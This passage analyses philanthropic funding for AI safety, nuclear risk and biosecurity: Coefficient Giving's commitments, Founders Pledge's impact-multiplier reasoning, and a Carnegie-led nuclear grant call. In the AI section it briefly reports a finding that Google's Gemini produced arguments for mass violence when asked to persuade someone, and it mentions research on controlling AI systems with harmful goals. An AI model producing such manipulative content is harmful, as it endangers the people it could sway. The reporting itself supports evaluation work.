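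Coefficient Giving's public grant lists don't match its own series, which shows $351 million for 2025. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated guide from a platform for public grant proposals, adds up the two relevant lists. Coefficient Giving's main AI fund shows only $324 million for 2025, although it should cover more kinds of work than the series. Adding a second fund, for global catastrophic risks in general, brings the total to $409 million. The lists also change retroactively. The second fund's total for 2025 fell from $97 million to $85 million in two weeks, probably because Coefficient Giving had changed the dates or categories of some grants.

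The lists are even less reliable for the current year. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to its AI portfolio in August 2026 alone, but in mid-October the main AI fund's list showed only $241 million for 2026 and lacked several of the largest grants. Anyone relying on the list would have thought that Coefficient Giving's AI grantmaking was shrinking.

### Commitments and yearly spending

These totals are commitments, so a large multi-year grant can make one year look exceptional, as it can in the nuclear counts. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a history of the field based on 323 documented events, reports that Open Philanthropy's support for technical safety rose from $6.6 million in 2016 to $43.2 million in 2017. Most of the increase was a single $30 million grant to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's 2021 grant of $11 million to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at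 Berkeley, was meant to last five years.

Three grants from 2026 are much larger. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation that works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, only $108 million is a firm commitment. The other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the research needs. Resolution will also pass on a small part of the money to other groups, which a careless researcher could count twice.

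Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they have harmful goals, will get more than $70 million over two years. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that it had already received $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, has a three-year renewal of $68 million. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. That is almost exactly a third of the renewal, so it is probably the first of three yearly payments.

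The announcements give no term for Resolution's grant, so the table assumes three years.

| Grantee | Commitment | Term | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | 3 years (assumed) | $53 million |
| Redwood Research | $70 million | 2 years | $35 million |
| Epoch AI | $68 million | 3 years | $23 million |
| Total | $298 million | | $111 million |

The three grants add almost $300 million to the commitments for 2026 but only about $111 million to a typical year's spending. The gap between commitments and spending is largest when commitments are rising. If all of Coefficient Giving's AI grants lasted three years and grantees spent them evenly, starting in the year of the commitment, spending in 2026 would be about $506 million, a third of the combined commitments from 2024, 2025 and 2026. That is half of the headline figure. If commitments then stopped growing, spending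 would keep rising for two more years. The same caution applies to the biosecurity figures, which are also grant totals.

A grantee with three years of committed money has little need for another donor's gift to keep running. It may still have room to expand, but the donor would have to judge that from the grantee's plans.

### How much AI safety depends on one funder

Manifund also estimates what other AI safety funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. The totals and shares below are calculated from its estimates.

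| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1,000 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Others | $62 million | $338 million |
| Total | $566 million | $1,852 million |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 72% | 54% |

Coefficient Giving's share may be falling, but this depends on very uncertain numbers. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is a guess, based on more than $130 million in grants that the foundation was finalising in June. By November it had not published a list of recipients. Without the foundation's grants, Coefficient Giving's share for 2026 would be 62 percent.

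The figure for Longview is no more certain. The summer edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) forecast $350 million from Longview in 2026, double the amount by which a running total on Longview's website had grown between January and June. By November, Manifund had cut this to $200 million, using a target from job advertisements that Longview had since taken down. The total for all funders was about $1.8 billion in both editions, but only because increases in other estimates offset the cut.

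The total for 2025 is probably too low, which exaggerates the growth. Manifund leaves that year blank for Astralis, a fund that supports AI safety work in Europe and Asia. Astralis distributed more than $30 million in its first 18 months, and it may have distributed some of that in 2025. Other money appears twice, for instance when Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes its own small grants. Manifund thinks the double counting is too small to change the overall picture.

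Some funders that appear separate share a donor. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, is also paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. But Coefficient Giving now spends other donors' money too, so its share of the field's funding overstates how much the field depends on Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

Government funding could make philanthropy less important. *A genealogy of AI safety* concludes that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, but the count of grants behind that conclusion misses too much philanthropy to support it. The count includes itemised grants but not the totals that funders report for themselves. It comes to $335 million from all sources between 2024 and mid-2026, whereas Coefficient Giving alone reports commitments of $519 million for 2024 and 2025.

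Some grantees depend on Coefficient Giving even more than the field does. It is Resolution's only funder for now. It also helped Redwood Research get started and still supports it, according to Smith's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026). Epoch AI's list for October 2026 has one other gift, $451,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. FAR.AI, another research organisation, has more mixed funding. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its backers.

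Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding is far larger than any share of nuclear philanthropy that Toma's figures show for the MacArthur Foundation, so a change in its strategy would do more damage. Its size also means that other donors are more likely to fund additional work if they give to an organisation it has rejected, but they then need a reason to disagree with the best-informed funder in the field.

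### Why the totals grew so quickly

Some evidence suggests that good projects may have been waiting for money all along. Coefficient Giving has removed approval steps that delayed grants, especially those clearly above its bar. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It approved $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after the first conversation. If slow approvals had been holding back good grants, the room for more funding already existed and other donors could have filled it. Coefficient Giving also expects to keep turning down good proposals, and names staff time as its main constraint.

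But Coefficient Giving probably lowered its bar as well. Outsiders can't check, because it publishes no numerical bar for either field. Its spending is also rising in unrelated causes, including global health and farm animal welfare, and TNW reports that it is on track to give about $2 billion in 2026, roughly twice its 2025 total. A larger budget is a simpler explanation than all these fields producing so many more good grants in the same year. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy Inflection Point* (2026), Tuna describes herself and Moskovitz as approaching a "spend-down rate", a pace of giving that will eventually use up their fortune. A funder with more to spend each year can lower its bar in every field, as Coefficient Giving has already done in global health.

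Coefficient Giving has another explanation, which applies mainly to AI. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking thinks that transformative AI may arrive within a few years and that organisations need time to prepare. Work that starts now would then be worth more than the same work started two years later. On this view, more grants meet the same funding bar because they are more valuable. The spending totals don't show whether this happened or the bar was lowered.

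Some of the growth comes from projects that exist only because money was available. Coefficient Giving opened *Project Tailwind* on the day of the September post to find founders of new AI safety organisations, and it offers some of them $200 million or more. It also encourages existing grantees to propose larger budgets, with more computing power and higher salaries.

Funding that creates new uses for money can still be worthwhile. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes how $143,000 from four donors and grantmakers helped start Timaeus, an alignment research group, in August 2023. Timaeus later merged into Resolution, so a small amount of early funding helped build an organisation that can now use far more. If the resulting work meets the funding bar, it counts as room for more funding, even though nobody could have listed it as an unfunded project in 2023.

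However, spending can grow much faster than the amount of research. Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute, whose chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, now leads the new organisation. Most of them already worked on alignment. Resolution expects to make faster progress by bringing them together and automating part of the research. The grant's counterfactual impact depends on how much faster they progress than they would have in their old jobs. Similarly, higher salaries add to a field's spending even if they only go to people who already work in it, but they may also attract researchers who would otherwise have joined an AI company.

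The conditional part of Resolution's grant will test absorptive capacity more directly. If Resolution can't hire enough good researchers or doesn't need the computing power, some of the $52 million may stay with Coefficient Giving, and the 2026 total will have included money the field could not use.

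## Founders Pledge's reasoning from the structure of each risk

Counts of past grants show how much money a field has, but not which projects would do the most good with more funding. Donors in global health can use trials to compare projects, but nobody can run a trial of ways to limit a nuclear war. Founders Pledge therefore reasons from the structure of the risk. It considers how bad different versions of a catastrophe would be, who could change the outcome, and which kinds of work other funders avoid.

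### Impact multipliers

Founders Pledge uses the term "impact multiplier" for a feature of the world that makes one funding opportunity more effective than another. In global health, one of the largest multipliers comes from helping the world's poorest people, because an extra dollar is worth far more to someone who has almost nothing. Facts about malaria and the low price of mosquito nets further narrow the choice of what to fund. Founders Pledge researched nuclear risk to get closer to finding an equivalent of those nets in nuclear security.

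Founders Pledge estimates the relative cost-effectiveness of nuclear grants, meaning how many times better one option is than another. It doesn't try to estimate their absolute cost-effectiveness, such as lives saved per dollar. Donors can therefore use its estimates to rank the options, but not to judge whether the best one meets a funding bar or is a better use of money than mosquito nets.

Independent multipliers compound, so a project that is ten times better than another in one respect and five times better in a second is fifty times better overall. But multipliers often aren't independent. For example, Founders Pledge advises donors to concentrate on both the great powers and the largest wars. Only great powers can fight the largest wars, so multiplying the two would count much of the same advantage twice.

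Its main example compares a nuclear terrorist attack that kills 100,000 people with an all-out nuclear war that kills 1 billion. All else equal, preventing the war is 10,000 times as effective. This assumes that the two events are equally likely and equally tractable, meaning that a dollar removes the same share of either risk. The expected number of deaths a dollar prevents is the probability of the event, times the deaths it would cause, times the share of the risk that the dollar removes. The table uses invented values to show how the comparison changes under different assumptions.

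| A terrorist attack, compared with all-out war | Factor in favour of preventing the war |
|---|---|
| Equally likely, equally tractable | 10,000 |
| 10 times as likely, equally tractable | 1,000 |
| 10 times as likely, 10 times as tractable | 100 |
| 100 times as likely, 100 times as tractable | 1 |

Differences in probability alone probably can't reverse the ranking. Founders Pledge cites an estimate that the chance of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia is 0.38 percent a year. If every such war killed a billion people, the expected toll would be 3.8 million a year, or 38 times the toll of one terrorist attack every year that killed 100,000 people. If only one in ten of those wars became all-out, the expected toll would still be about 4 times that of the annual attacks.

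Tractability is much harder to estimate, and it could determine the conclusion. Founders Pledge concedes in a footnote to its earlier write-up of the argument that all else is obviously not equal and that the tractability of controlling escalation is crucial.

The guide's best evidence of tractability comes from the end of the Cold War. Carnegie and MacArthur paid for Harvard research on the fate of Soviet nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union broke up. The research probably sped up the Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991, which led the US government to spend more than $5 billion by 2005 and helped eliminate over 7,500 warheads. Founders Pledge puts the philanthropic cost at $5 million to $10 million and gives the two foundations 10 percent of the credit, a figure it calls subjective. Ten percent of $5 billion is $500 million, so by these estimates the foundations moved $50 of government money for each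 dollar they spent, even at the higher cost.

Founders Pledge uses this case to show why donors should fund policy advocacy, but the multiplier of 50 comes from a famous success. If one such attempt in fifty worked and the rest moved no government money, the average multiplier would be 1. The case also fits poorly with the advice to concentrate on the largest wars, because people at the time mainly feared that loose weapons would fall into the wrong hands. The foundations' money had a large effect because senators were already considering a law.

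### The argument for work after the first strike

Most nuclear philanthropy is "left of boom", meaning it tries to prevent the first use of a nuclear weapon through arms control, disarmament and similar work. Right-of-boom work deals with what happens afterwards, including limiting escalation, ending the war, and protecting and feeding the survivors. Founders Pledge argues that new donors should favour right-of-boom work because damage grows faster than the size of a war, nobody knows which interventions work, and other funders have avoided it.

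The claim about damage starts from Hiroshima, where one bomb killed between 70,000 and 140,000 people. If deaths rose in proportion to bombs, 100 such bombs would kill 7 million to 14 million. Founders Pledge cites 2022 climate modelling by Xia and colleagues, who estimated that a war of that size between India and Pakistan would kill 27 million people directly. They also estimated that over 250 million could starve because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Together, these deaths would be at least about 20 times the proportional estimate.

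Other scientists dispute how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere, and many famine models assume that people don't adapt. Founders Pledge replies that halving the estimate would still leave more than 100 million people starving. It adds that the largest wars might end civilisation, and that nobody can be sure society would recover or that a recovered society would be a good place to live.

A reader of the guide pointed out that, across the wars Xia and colleagues modelled, the number of people without food rises almost in a straight line with the amount of soot (a line through zero explains 96.8 percent of the variation). Most of the disproportionate jump may therefore come between one bomb and a hundred, rather than between a regional war and an all-out one. Founders Pledge expects the curve to flatten eventually, because extra soot matters less once the sky is dark and attackers run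 out of useful targets.

Founders Pledge considers the exact relationship between a nuclear war's size and its damage unimportant, since donors need only distinguish roughly between small and large wars. But the relationship affects the choice between preventing wars and limiting them. If damage is proportional to size, halving the size of a war is worth as much as halving its probability. If damage rises with the square of the size, halving the size removes three quarters of the damage, and limiting wars looks better. Where damage levels off as wars get larger, limiting them looks worse. The case for limiting wars is therefore strongest for stopping a war after a handful of weapons, and weaker for reducing the size of one that has already become enormous.

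The uncertainty about interventions is easier to accept. The only nuclear war involved two bombs and one nuclear power, so theories about escalation are mostly impossible to test. Experts disagree about whether some policies help or harm. Founders Pledge gives the example of complete nuclear disarmament, which might lead states to develop biological weapons as a substitute deterrent. The same reader asked whether biological programmes had grown as the world's nuclear stockpile fell from about 64,000 weapons in 1986 to 9,400 in 2022, which would be one way to check.

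Founders Pledge responds to this uncertainty with "robust diversification", an idea it borrowed from its climate research. Donors combine approaches that are likely to fail in different circumstances, and they favour work that still helps if things go badly. For example, arms control is worth most if governments are willing to cooperate, while plans for ending a nuclear war are worth most if cooperation and deterrence have both failed. The field already funds plenty of prevention, so one new donor can improve the mix by giving only to right-of-boom work.

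### How Founders Pledge counted the grants

That advice depends on how much right-of-boom work other donors already fund. Founders Pledge searched the nuclear grants in the Peace and Security Funding Index and picked out those whose descriptions sounded like right-of-boom work. It included unclear cases and added grants from other sources, such as Open Philanthropy's database. It concluded that right-of-boom projects receive at most one-thirtieth of the field's philanthropic funding.

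The amounts below are calculated from its published list of grants.

| Type of work | Grants |
|---|---|
| Effects of nuclear war on climate and society | $7.98 million |
| Food production after a catastrophe | $4.47 million |
| Escalation control and nuclear command systems | $1.00 million |
| Unclear cases | $3.26 million |
| Total | $16.71 million |

The estimate looks high. The unclear cases include $1,000 to the disarmament group Global Zero for emergency food relief in 2020, which may have had nothing to do with nuclear war. A $500,000 grant to the University of California at Berkeley appears twice with identical details. Two $1 million entries for Rutgers University could be instalments of a $3 million grant that is also listed. Without these possible duplicates, the total would be $14.2 million, or about one dollar in 37.

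But "at most" is still too strong, because a search of short descriptions will miss general support for think tanks whose staff study escalation. Founders Pledge accepts that it may also have missed or mislabelled some grants. James Acton, who co-directs the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Founders Pledge he would be surprised if the true share were as high as one in thirty. His view is useful support because he knows the field, although he also reviewed the analysis.

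Founders Pledge was most interested in how to keep a small nuclear war from growing, but only about $1 million on the list, or roughly one dollar in 500, clearly went to escalation control or command systems. Most of the other clearly right-of-boom money went to climate modelling and food research, and Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures provided more than four fifths of the clear right-of-boom total. The one-in-thirty figure for right-of-boom work as a whole therefore understates how neglected escalation research is and overstates how neglected climate modelling and food research are.

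Governments may do much more of this work. US Strategic Command plans for how a nuclear war would be fought, but Founders Pledge could not find out how much it spends on limiting or ending one. Founders Pledge believes that only pockets of the government take the subject seriously and that military planners concentrate on winning. It also agrees with Acton that the command's interest makes outside research more valuable, because officials are easier to influence on subjects they already care about. Founders Pledge therefore treats both government neglect and government interest as reasons to give, which makes its argument hard to test against what governments do.

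### Whether neglect makes the work worth funding

Neglect by other funders is a reason to give only if they stayed away for bad reasons. Founders Pledge considers eight explanations for the neglect, several of which have little to do with cost-effectiveness. For example, foundation boards may dislike the association with Cold War hawks, and some donors may want disarmament for its own sake. Acton thought that people on the left avoid the subject because it might justify new low-yield weapons, and people on the right because they don't want to look like Dr. Strangelove. Researchers may also not propose such projects because they assume no one will fund them.

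Two of the explanations, that the work is futile and that it is dangerous, would be good reasons not to fund the work. Founders Pledge responds to the first by saying that nobody knows whether a nuclear war can be limited. That is true, but it doesn't mean the two possibilities are equally likely. One commenter pointed out that even if escalation can be influenced, philanthropists might not be able to influence it, because decisions become more centralised and political once a war begins. Christian Ruhl, who wrote the analysis, agreed that this was probably the biggest issue, but he still expected to find some easy gains because so few people had looked for them.

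The size of the gain depends on how quickly returns fall as spending rises. Founders Pledge treats the 30-to-1 difference in spending as a possible 30-fold impact multiplier. This would follow if the two kinds of work were equally promising at the same level of funding and the value of the next dollar were inversely proportional to the money already spent. If that value fell more slowly, with the square root of spending, the multiplier would be about 5. If right-of-boom work were only a thirtieth as promising at the same level of funding, it would have no advantage even with inversely proportional returns. Another commenter, whose own research had produced cost-effectiveness models, thought donors should use such models because neglect doesn't prove that the work is effective.

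A reader argued that donors should count future spending when they measure neglect, since governments would spend enormous sums after a nuclear war. With a 0.1 percent chance of war each year and a response of $1 trillion, the expected spending is $1 billion a year. Even if money were a thirtieth as useful after the war as before it, this would be worth over $30 million a year, about the same as all nuclear philanthropy after MacArthur's exit and the 32 percent fall that Founders Pledge expected.

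Ruhl replied that a war may escalate within hours, that donors' investments might be worthless afterwards, and that hotlines and new policies take years to set up. Another participant thought that money might be thousands of times less useful after a war, since nobody could install a hotline between two capitals already at war, however much they spent. Discounted by a factor of 1,000, the future spending is worth only $1 million a year. This reply is convincing for hotlines and war plans, but less so for feeding survivors, because governments could do a great deal with money after the first strike.

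The charge that the work is dangerous is harder to dismiss. Leaders may take more risks if they believe they can limit a nuclear war or that their population can survive one. Founders Pledge replies that a war could start by accident whatever leaders believe, so someone should prepare for it. It adds that civil defence might discourage an attacker by making an attack's results less certain. A reader objected that uncertainty is a standard explanation for war.

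To use invented numbers, if preparation reduces the expected damage of a nuclear war by 20 percent, it does more good than harm unless it also raises the probability of war by more than 25 percent. Nobody could detect a rise of that size, since one estimate that Founders Pledge cites puts the annual probability anywhere between 0.1 and 10 percent. Founders Pledge calls the concern valid and thinks that research on escalation could help resolve it, which is a reason to fund that research before bunkers.

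Founders Pledge's largest grant of 2025 funded such a study. Its *2025 Impact Report* records $400,000 for a one-year project on how to end a nuclear war, led by Jeffrey Lewis of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies and Kori Schake of the American Enterprise Institute. Founders Pledge developed the proposal with Lewis, who had reviewed its original analysis. Helping to develop a proposal makes sense if researchers have stopped proposing this kind of work. It also means that there was no queue of applicants from which to estimate how much more money the subject could use.

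When Founders Pledge puts a figure on room for more funding, it relies on conversations with experts and potential grantees and on the cost of earlier grants. The 2023 guide's top recommendation was research on deterrence among the United States, Russia and China, including how to limit a war between them. Founders Pledge estimated that a good project at one institution would cost $250,000 to $500,000 a year, and that a programme across several institutions could use $1 million to $10 million. It used the impact multipliers to choose the subject, but not to estimate these amounts.

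### Backchannel diplomacy

Founders Pledge has put more money into unofficial talks between rival states than into right-of-boom research. These talks are called Track 2 dialogues, or Track 1.5 if serving officials take part. In 2025, Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund gave a total of about $1.67 million to ten grantees.

| Grantee | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| James Martin Center and American Enterprise Institute | $400,000 | Research on ending a nuclear war |
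| Pacific Forum | $250,000 | US-China-Russia dialogue on nuclear weapons and strategy |
| Center for a New American Security | $250,000 | Dialogue with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan on AI |
| INHR | $200,000 | US-China dialogue on advanced AI and biosecurity |
| Institute for Progress | $150,000 | Government expertise on AI and biosecurity |
| Institute for Security and Technology | $140,000 | Planning for US-China dialogues on AI |
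| Arms Control Negotiation Academy | $100,000 | AI in the training of arms control experts |
| Tarbell Center | $100,000 | Journalism about AI |
| Brookings and Hoover Institutions | $50,000 | Briefings for officials on US-China AI dialogues |
| Inter Mediate | $40,000 | Dialogues among nuclear-armed states, through a consortium Founders Pledge helped to found |

Six of the ten grants, worth about $930,000, paid for dialogues or for work based on them. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* gives the reasons. Rival states often misread each other's intentions, and each may arm in response to what the other considers defence. A defector from the Soviet biological weapons programme said he and his colleagues had taken American defensive research as proof of a secret offensive programme. If scientists from the two countries had talked more, the Soviet Union might have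 felt less need to build the largest biological weapons programme in history.

Experts at these dialogues can also work out details that diplomats have no time for, and they can keep talking when governments stop. Founders Pledge thinks the strongest argument for the dialogues is that they can put an idea in front of people close to both governments at once, whereas a Western donor can't easily pay for policy advocacy in China. A session usually costs between $100,000 and $300,000, which Founders Pledge thinks compares well with reaching the same people through research papers and newspaper articles.

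Founders Pledge draws its historical evidence mostly from the Pugwash Conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists met during the Cold War. Participants suggested using sealed seismic detectors to monitor a ban on nuclear tests without sending inspectors. Two senior American officials credited this suggestion with a breakthrough in the talks that led to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, although the treaty didn't use the detectors. Founders Pledge is careful about such claims, partly because organisers like to promote themselves. It also gives little weight to a statistical finding that official mediation works 1.2 times as well alongside unofficial talks, since governments may allow unofficial talks mainly in disputes that are easier to settle.

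The case for room for more funding depends on the estimate of $1 million to $4 million a year for backchannel programmes involving the United States. Founders Pledge gives no list of grants to support the estimate. At the usual cost per session, this amount would pay for 3 to 40 sessions a year, a wide range for a field in which Founders Pledge is one of the largest funders.

The published grants fit the estimate fairly well. The Ford Foundation gave the Brookings Institution $270,000 in 2019 for about 20 months of US-China dialogues, and a 2021 Ford grant provided $209,000 for about 18 months of dialogues and research. But larger projects are difficult to classify. Founders Pledge has made or advised on grants of $2.4 million and $3 million that each included some dialogues with China and Russia among other work. The choice between counting all of such a grant and counting only the part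 spent on meetings could change the total as much as any real change in funding.

A single case provides stronger evidence of a funding gap. Founders Pledge's *Reduce Global Catastrophic Risks this Giving Season* says the only US-China dialogue on strategic nuclear issues faced collapse for lack of money, until a $200,000 grant to Pacific Forum allowed it to resume. Because the organisers were in place and the talks had stopped, the grant's effect is fairly clear. According to Founders Pledge, Reuters later reported that Chinese delegates at these talks gave assurances that China would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan, though Founders Pledge warns against taking such statements at face value.

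Dialogues may be limited by access as well as money, since organisers need to reach senior officials in both countries. Founders Pledge thinks that spending less on meetings may be counterproductive, because the frank conversations tend to happen over dinner or drinks. It has helped to create a forum at the US National Academies to coordinate dialogues. Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks* explains that this coordination is meant to prevent duplication as well as find gaps. If dialogues already duplicate one another, some of the next million dollars would go to talks that add little.

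The fund's own accounts show that it was not short of money at the end of 2025. It received $8.25 million that year and had a balance of $7.46 million in early December, enough to pay for this whole field for about two to seven years at the estimated rate of spending. Much of the money had arrived late in the year, and the fund planned to spend most of it in the coming quarters. Until it did, an extra gift would have had less effect than the small size of the field suggests.

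### Biosecurity

Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* starts from a similar structure, in which the worst pandemics would do disproportionate damage and are disproportionately neglected. But one premise of the nuclear argument is missing, because Founders Pledge writes that in biosecurity "we know what to do".

*Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* lists specific things to fund, such as screening of DNA orders, better protective equipment, germicidal light, and genetic sequencing that can detect an unfamiliar pathogen. Several of these would help against almost any disease, so they meet the test of still being useful in the worst cases. Donors can also compare them more directly than nuclear policies. Founders Pledge's *Germicidal Ultraviolet Light and Disease Transmission Reduction* compares far-UVC lamps with an older kind of ultraviolet lamp installed high in a room.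 It concludes that far-UVC may have the larger upside but more unknowns, and that a mixture will probably be necessary.

If donors can judge how well the options work, they have less reason to choose between them by how neglected they are. Founders Pledge's recommendations reflect this, since they name organisations with fairly concrete tasks. *New research and recommendations on catastrophic biological risks* recommends SecureBio and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). Founders Pledge also made a $3 million grant to help launch IBBIS, according to *Our biosecurity and pandemic prevention strategy in a nutshell*. The grant was almost twice the total that its risk fund gave in 2025.

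As in the nuclear field, biosecurity grantmakers may be unsure whether a grant will do harm. Research on dangerous pathogens can help an attacker, and other countries can mistake a defence programme for a weapons programme. The biosecurity guide therefore includes a checklist that grantmakers can use to screen for both problems.

The field's neglect has changed the most. Founders Pledge now estimates that philanthropists spend tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars a year on catastrophic biosecurity. Coefficient Giving's commitments for 2026 alone are about four times the annual total for this work in the early 2024 spreadsheet. If the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to spending, that increase cuts the neglect multiplier to about a quarter of its earlier value. The damage from an engineered pandemic hasn't changed, so the argument about severity still holds,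 but a donor needs new figures for the rest.

The biosecurity guide is also less independent of the main funders than the nuclear one. The two outside reviewers listed on its Founders Pledge page worked for Effective Giving and Open Philanthropy, the two largest funders of catastrophic biosecurity in that spreadsheet. Its author, Christian Ruhl, later joined Open Philanthropy's biosecurity team. The reviewers' knowledge probably improved the guide, but because of these ties, when Founders Pledge and Coefficient Giving agree about a gap, the second opinion adds little.

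### AI safety

In June 2024, *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Barnes, 2024) set out Founders Pledge's AI analysis and linked it to the earlier guides on nuclear and biological risks. Founders Pledge named four areas that needed money and recommended one organisation for each: the Centre for Long-Term Resilience for society's resilience, the Institute for Law and AI for government capacity, the Effective Institutions Project for coordination among the major players, and FAR.AI for technical safety research.

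By 2026 the gaps were narrower. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants worth about $1.16 million, including $200,000 directly from its community. Three were meant to help regulators test AI models. FAR.AI received $500,000 and Apart Research $200,000 to evaluate whether models manipulate people. This work was intended for the EU AI Office before it gained enforcement powers in August. The EvalEval Coalition received $63,000 for a public dashboard that makes results from different tests comparable.

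The other two grants addressed what Founders Pledge calls durability, the risk that governments dismantle safety institutions or that organisations duplicate each other's work. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience received $100,000 for polling and communications to defend Britain's AI safety institutions. Future Matters received $301,600 to coordinate about 130 organisations in AI policy and biosecurity.

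The nuclear field's case for policy leverage also applies well to AI safety. A regulator with legal powers but too few testers is in a similar position to the US Senate in 1991, when lawmakers wanted to act but lacked a detailed plan. A small grant might again influence a much larger public effort. Results are also easier to see than in nuclear security. Founders Pledge reports that after FAR.AI showed that Google's Gemini would produce arguments for mass violence when asked to persuade someone, Google built its own tests and cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. That doesn't measure any reduction in the risk of catastrophe, but nuclear grants rarely produce even this much evidence.

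The argument about damage applies less well to AI. Founders Pledge can roughly compare the size of nuclear wars by the number of weapons. It has no similar scale for AI disasters, and no equivalent of the factor of 10,000 for ranking manipulation tests against other work, such as research on whether AI systems pursue hidden goals. It chose manipulation based on which tests are missing and when a regulator needs them. Founders Pledge notes that Google is the only major AI company whose safety framework formally tracks the ability of AI systems to manipulate people.

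Nuclear risk as a whole is now more neglected than AI safety. Manifund expects AI safety funders to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, roughly 40 times the annual philanthropy for nuclear risk. By the rule that gave right-of-boom work a 30-fold advantage, the next dollar would do about 40 times as much good in nuclear work as in AI, unless AI were much more dangerous, urgent or tractable. Founders Pledge considers AI urgent because it expects advanced systems to arrive sooner than people had assumed. A donor who rejects that forecast can't use the funding totals to justify the same recommendation.

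Within AI safety, gaps can persist because the largest funders are unable or unwilling to fill them. Founders Pledge says it looks for gaps where those funders' money would be too slow, too politically constrained or too closely tied to particular people. As with right-of-boom work, the test is whether funders have left a gap for reasons unrelated to a project's effectiveness. This reasoning could justify the grant for political communications in Britain, where a large foreign donor might be a liability.

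The test is harder to apply to FAR.AI, which has several large backers and might have used some of their money for the manipulation tests if the $500,000 had not arrived. Coefficient Giving offers donors a different reason to support such grantees. Many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source, so each dollar from another donor can allow Good Ventures to give roughly one more. In those cases a gift could be worth up to twice its face value, even though the organisation is already well funded.

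## What open calls for proposals reveal about unmet demand

An open call for proposals creates a queue of applicants, which Founders Pledge lacked in its study of how to end a nuclear war. A funder announces which subjects it will consider and the most it will pay for one project. Applicants send short notes, and reviewers invite those with the best notes to submit full proposals.

The funder can then add up how much applicants requested, how much of that was for proposals its reviewers found promising, and how much it awarded. The promising requests minus the awards are easy to present as a funding gap. This difference is better evidence of unmet demand than a fall in a field's total income, because it comes from people who want to do particular work at a particular price. But applicants write their own budgets, and applying takes little effort.

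### The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers

Carnegie Corporation of New York organises the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, the nuclear field's main example of an open call. It founded the group with Founders Pledge, Longview Philanthropy, the peacebuilding organisation PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. Carnegie promised up to $4 million of the initial $10.2 million, according to its *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced by Carnegie Corporation* (2025).

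The members don't pool their money. Open Nuclear Network, which belongs to PAX sapiens, says each member assesses the applications and decides for itself what to fund, though members may match each other's contributions. The consortium therefore has no single funding bar, and a proposal that one member finds promising may fall well below another member's bar.

For the first round, Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Call for Proposals* (2025) invited requests of $50,000 to $750,000 for projects of up to two years. Applicants could choose among five subjects: new technologies such as AI and space systems, the future of arms control, risk modelling with public data, training, and crisis management. They had six weeks to write a note of up to 1,000 words on the problem, the likely effect on nuclear risk, the audience, the team and the budget. Every member was to read every note, and outside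 experts would review the proposals that advanced.

Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports nearly 500 applications and 12 awards worth $5.44 million. About one application in 40 received an award, and the awards total 8 percent of the more than $68 million in promising proposals that Longview Philanthropy reports. The descriptions below are shortened from Carnegie's.

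| Grantee | Award | Project |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Council | $680,000 | Wargames about limited nuclear strikes |
| New America | $650,000 | Stopping escalation after a first nuclear strike |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | $600,000 | Checking whether satellites carry nuclear warheads |
| University of Wisconsin–Madison | $491,000 | An open model of the effects of nuclear war |
| Council on Strategic Risks | $487,000 | Dialogues on keeping nuclear weapons out of space |
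| Verification Research, Training and Information Centre | $473,500 | Estimating China's nuclear capacity from public sources |
| Search for Common Ground | $450,000 | Simulating escalation and ways to reverse it |
| Inter Mediate | $440,000 | Crisis channels between rival nuclear states |
| Perry World House | $385,000 | Confidence-building between the United States and China |
| Center for a New American Security | $317,500 | Deterring Russia during a crisis in two regions |
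| Foreign Policy Research Institute | $275,000 | Modelling nuclear escalation in orbit |
| Carnegie Endowment | $190,000 | A strategic agenda for China and the West |

The Atlantic Council, New America and Wisconsin projects, all right-of-boom work, received a third of the money, far above the one-thirtieth that Founders Pledge had estimated for the field. Twelve grants are a small sample, but they suggest that researchers will propose this work when somebody offers to pay for it. The proposals in an open call depend a great deal on what the funders say they want. This time the funders had explicitly asked for ways to limit and end a nuclear war. They had also mentioned space, and three projects about weapons in orbit received a quarter of the money.

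### How much of the $62.6 million is room

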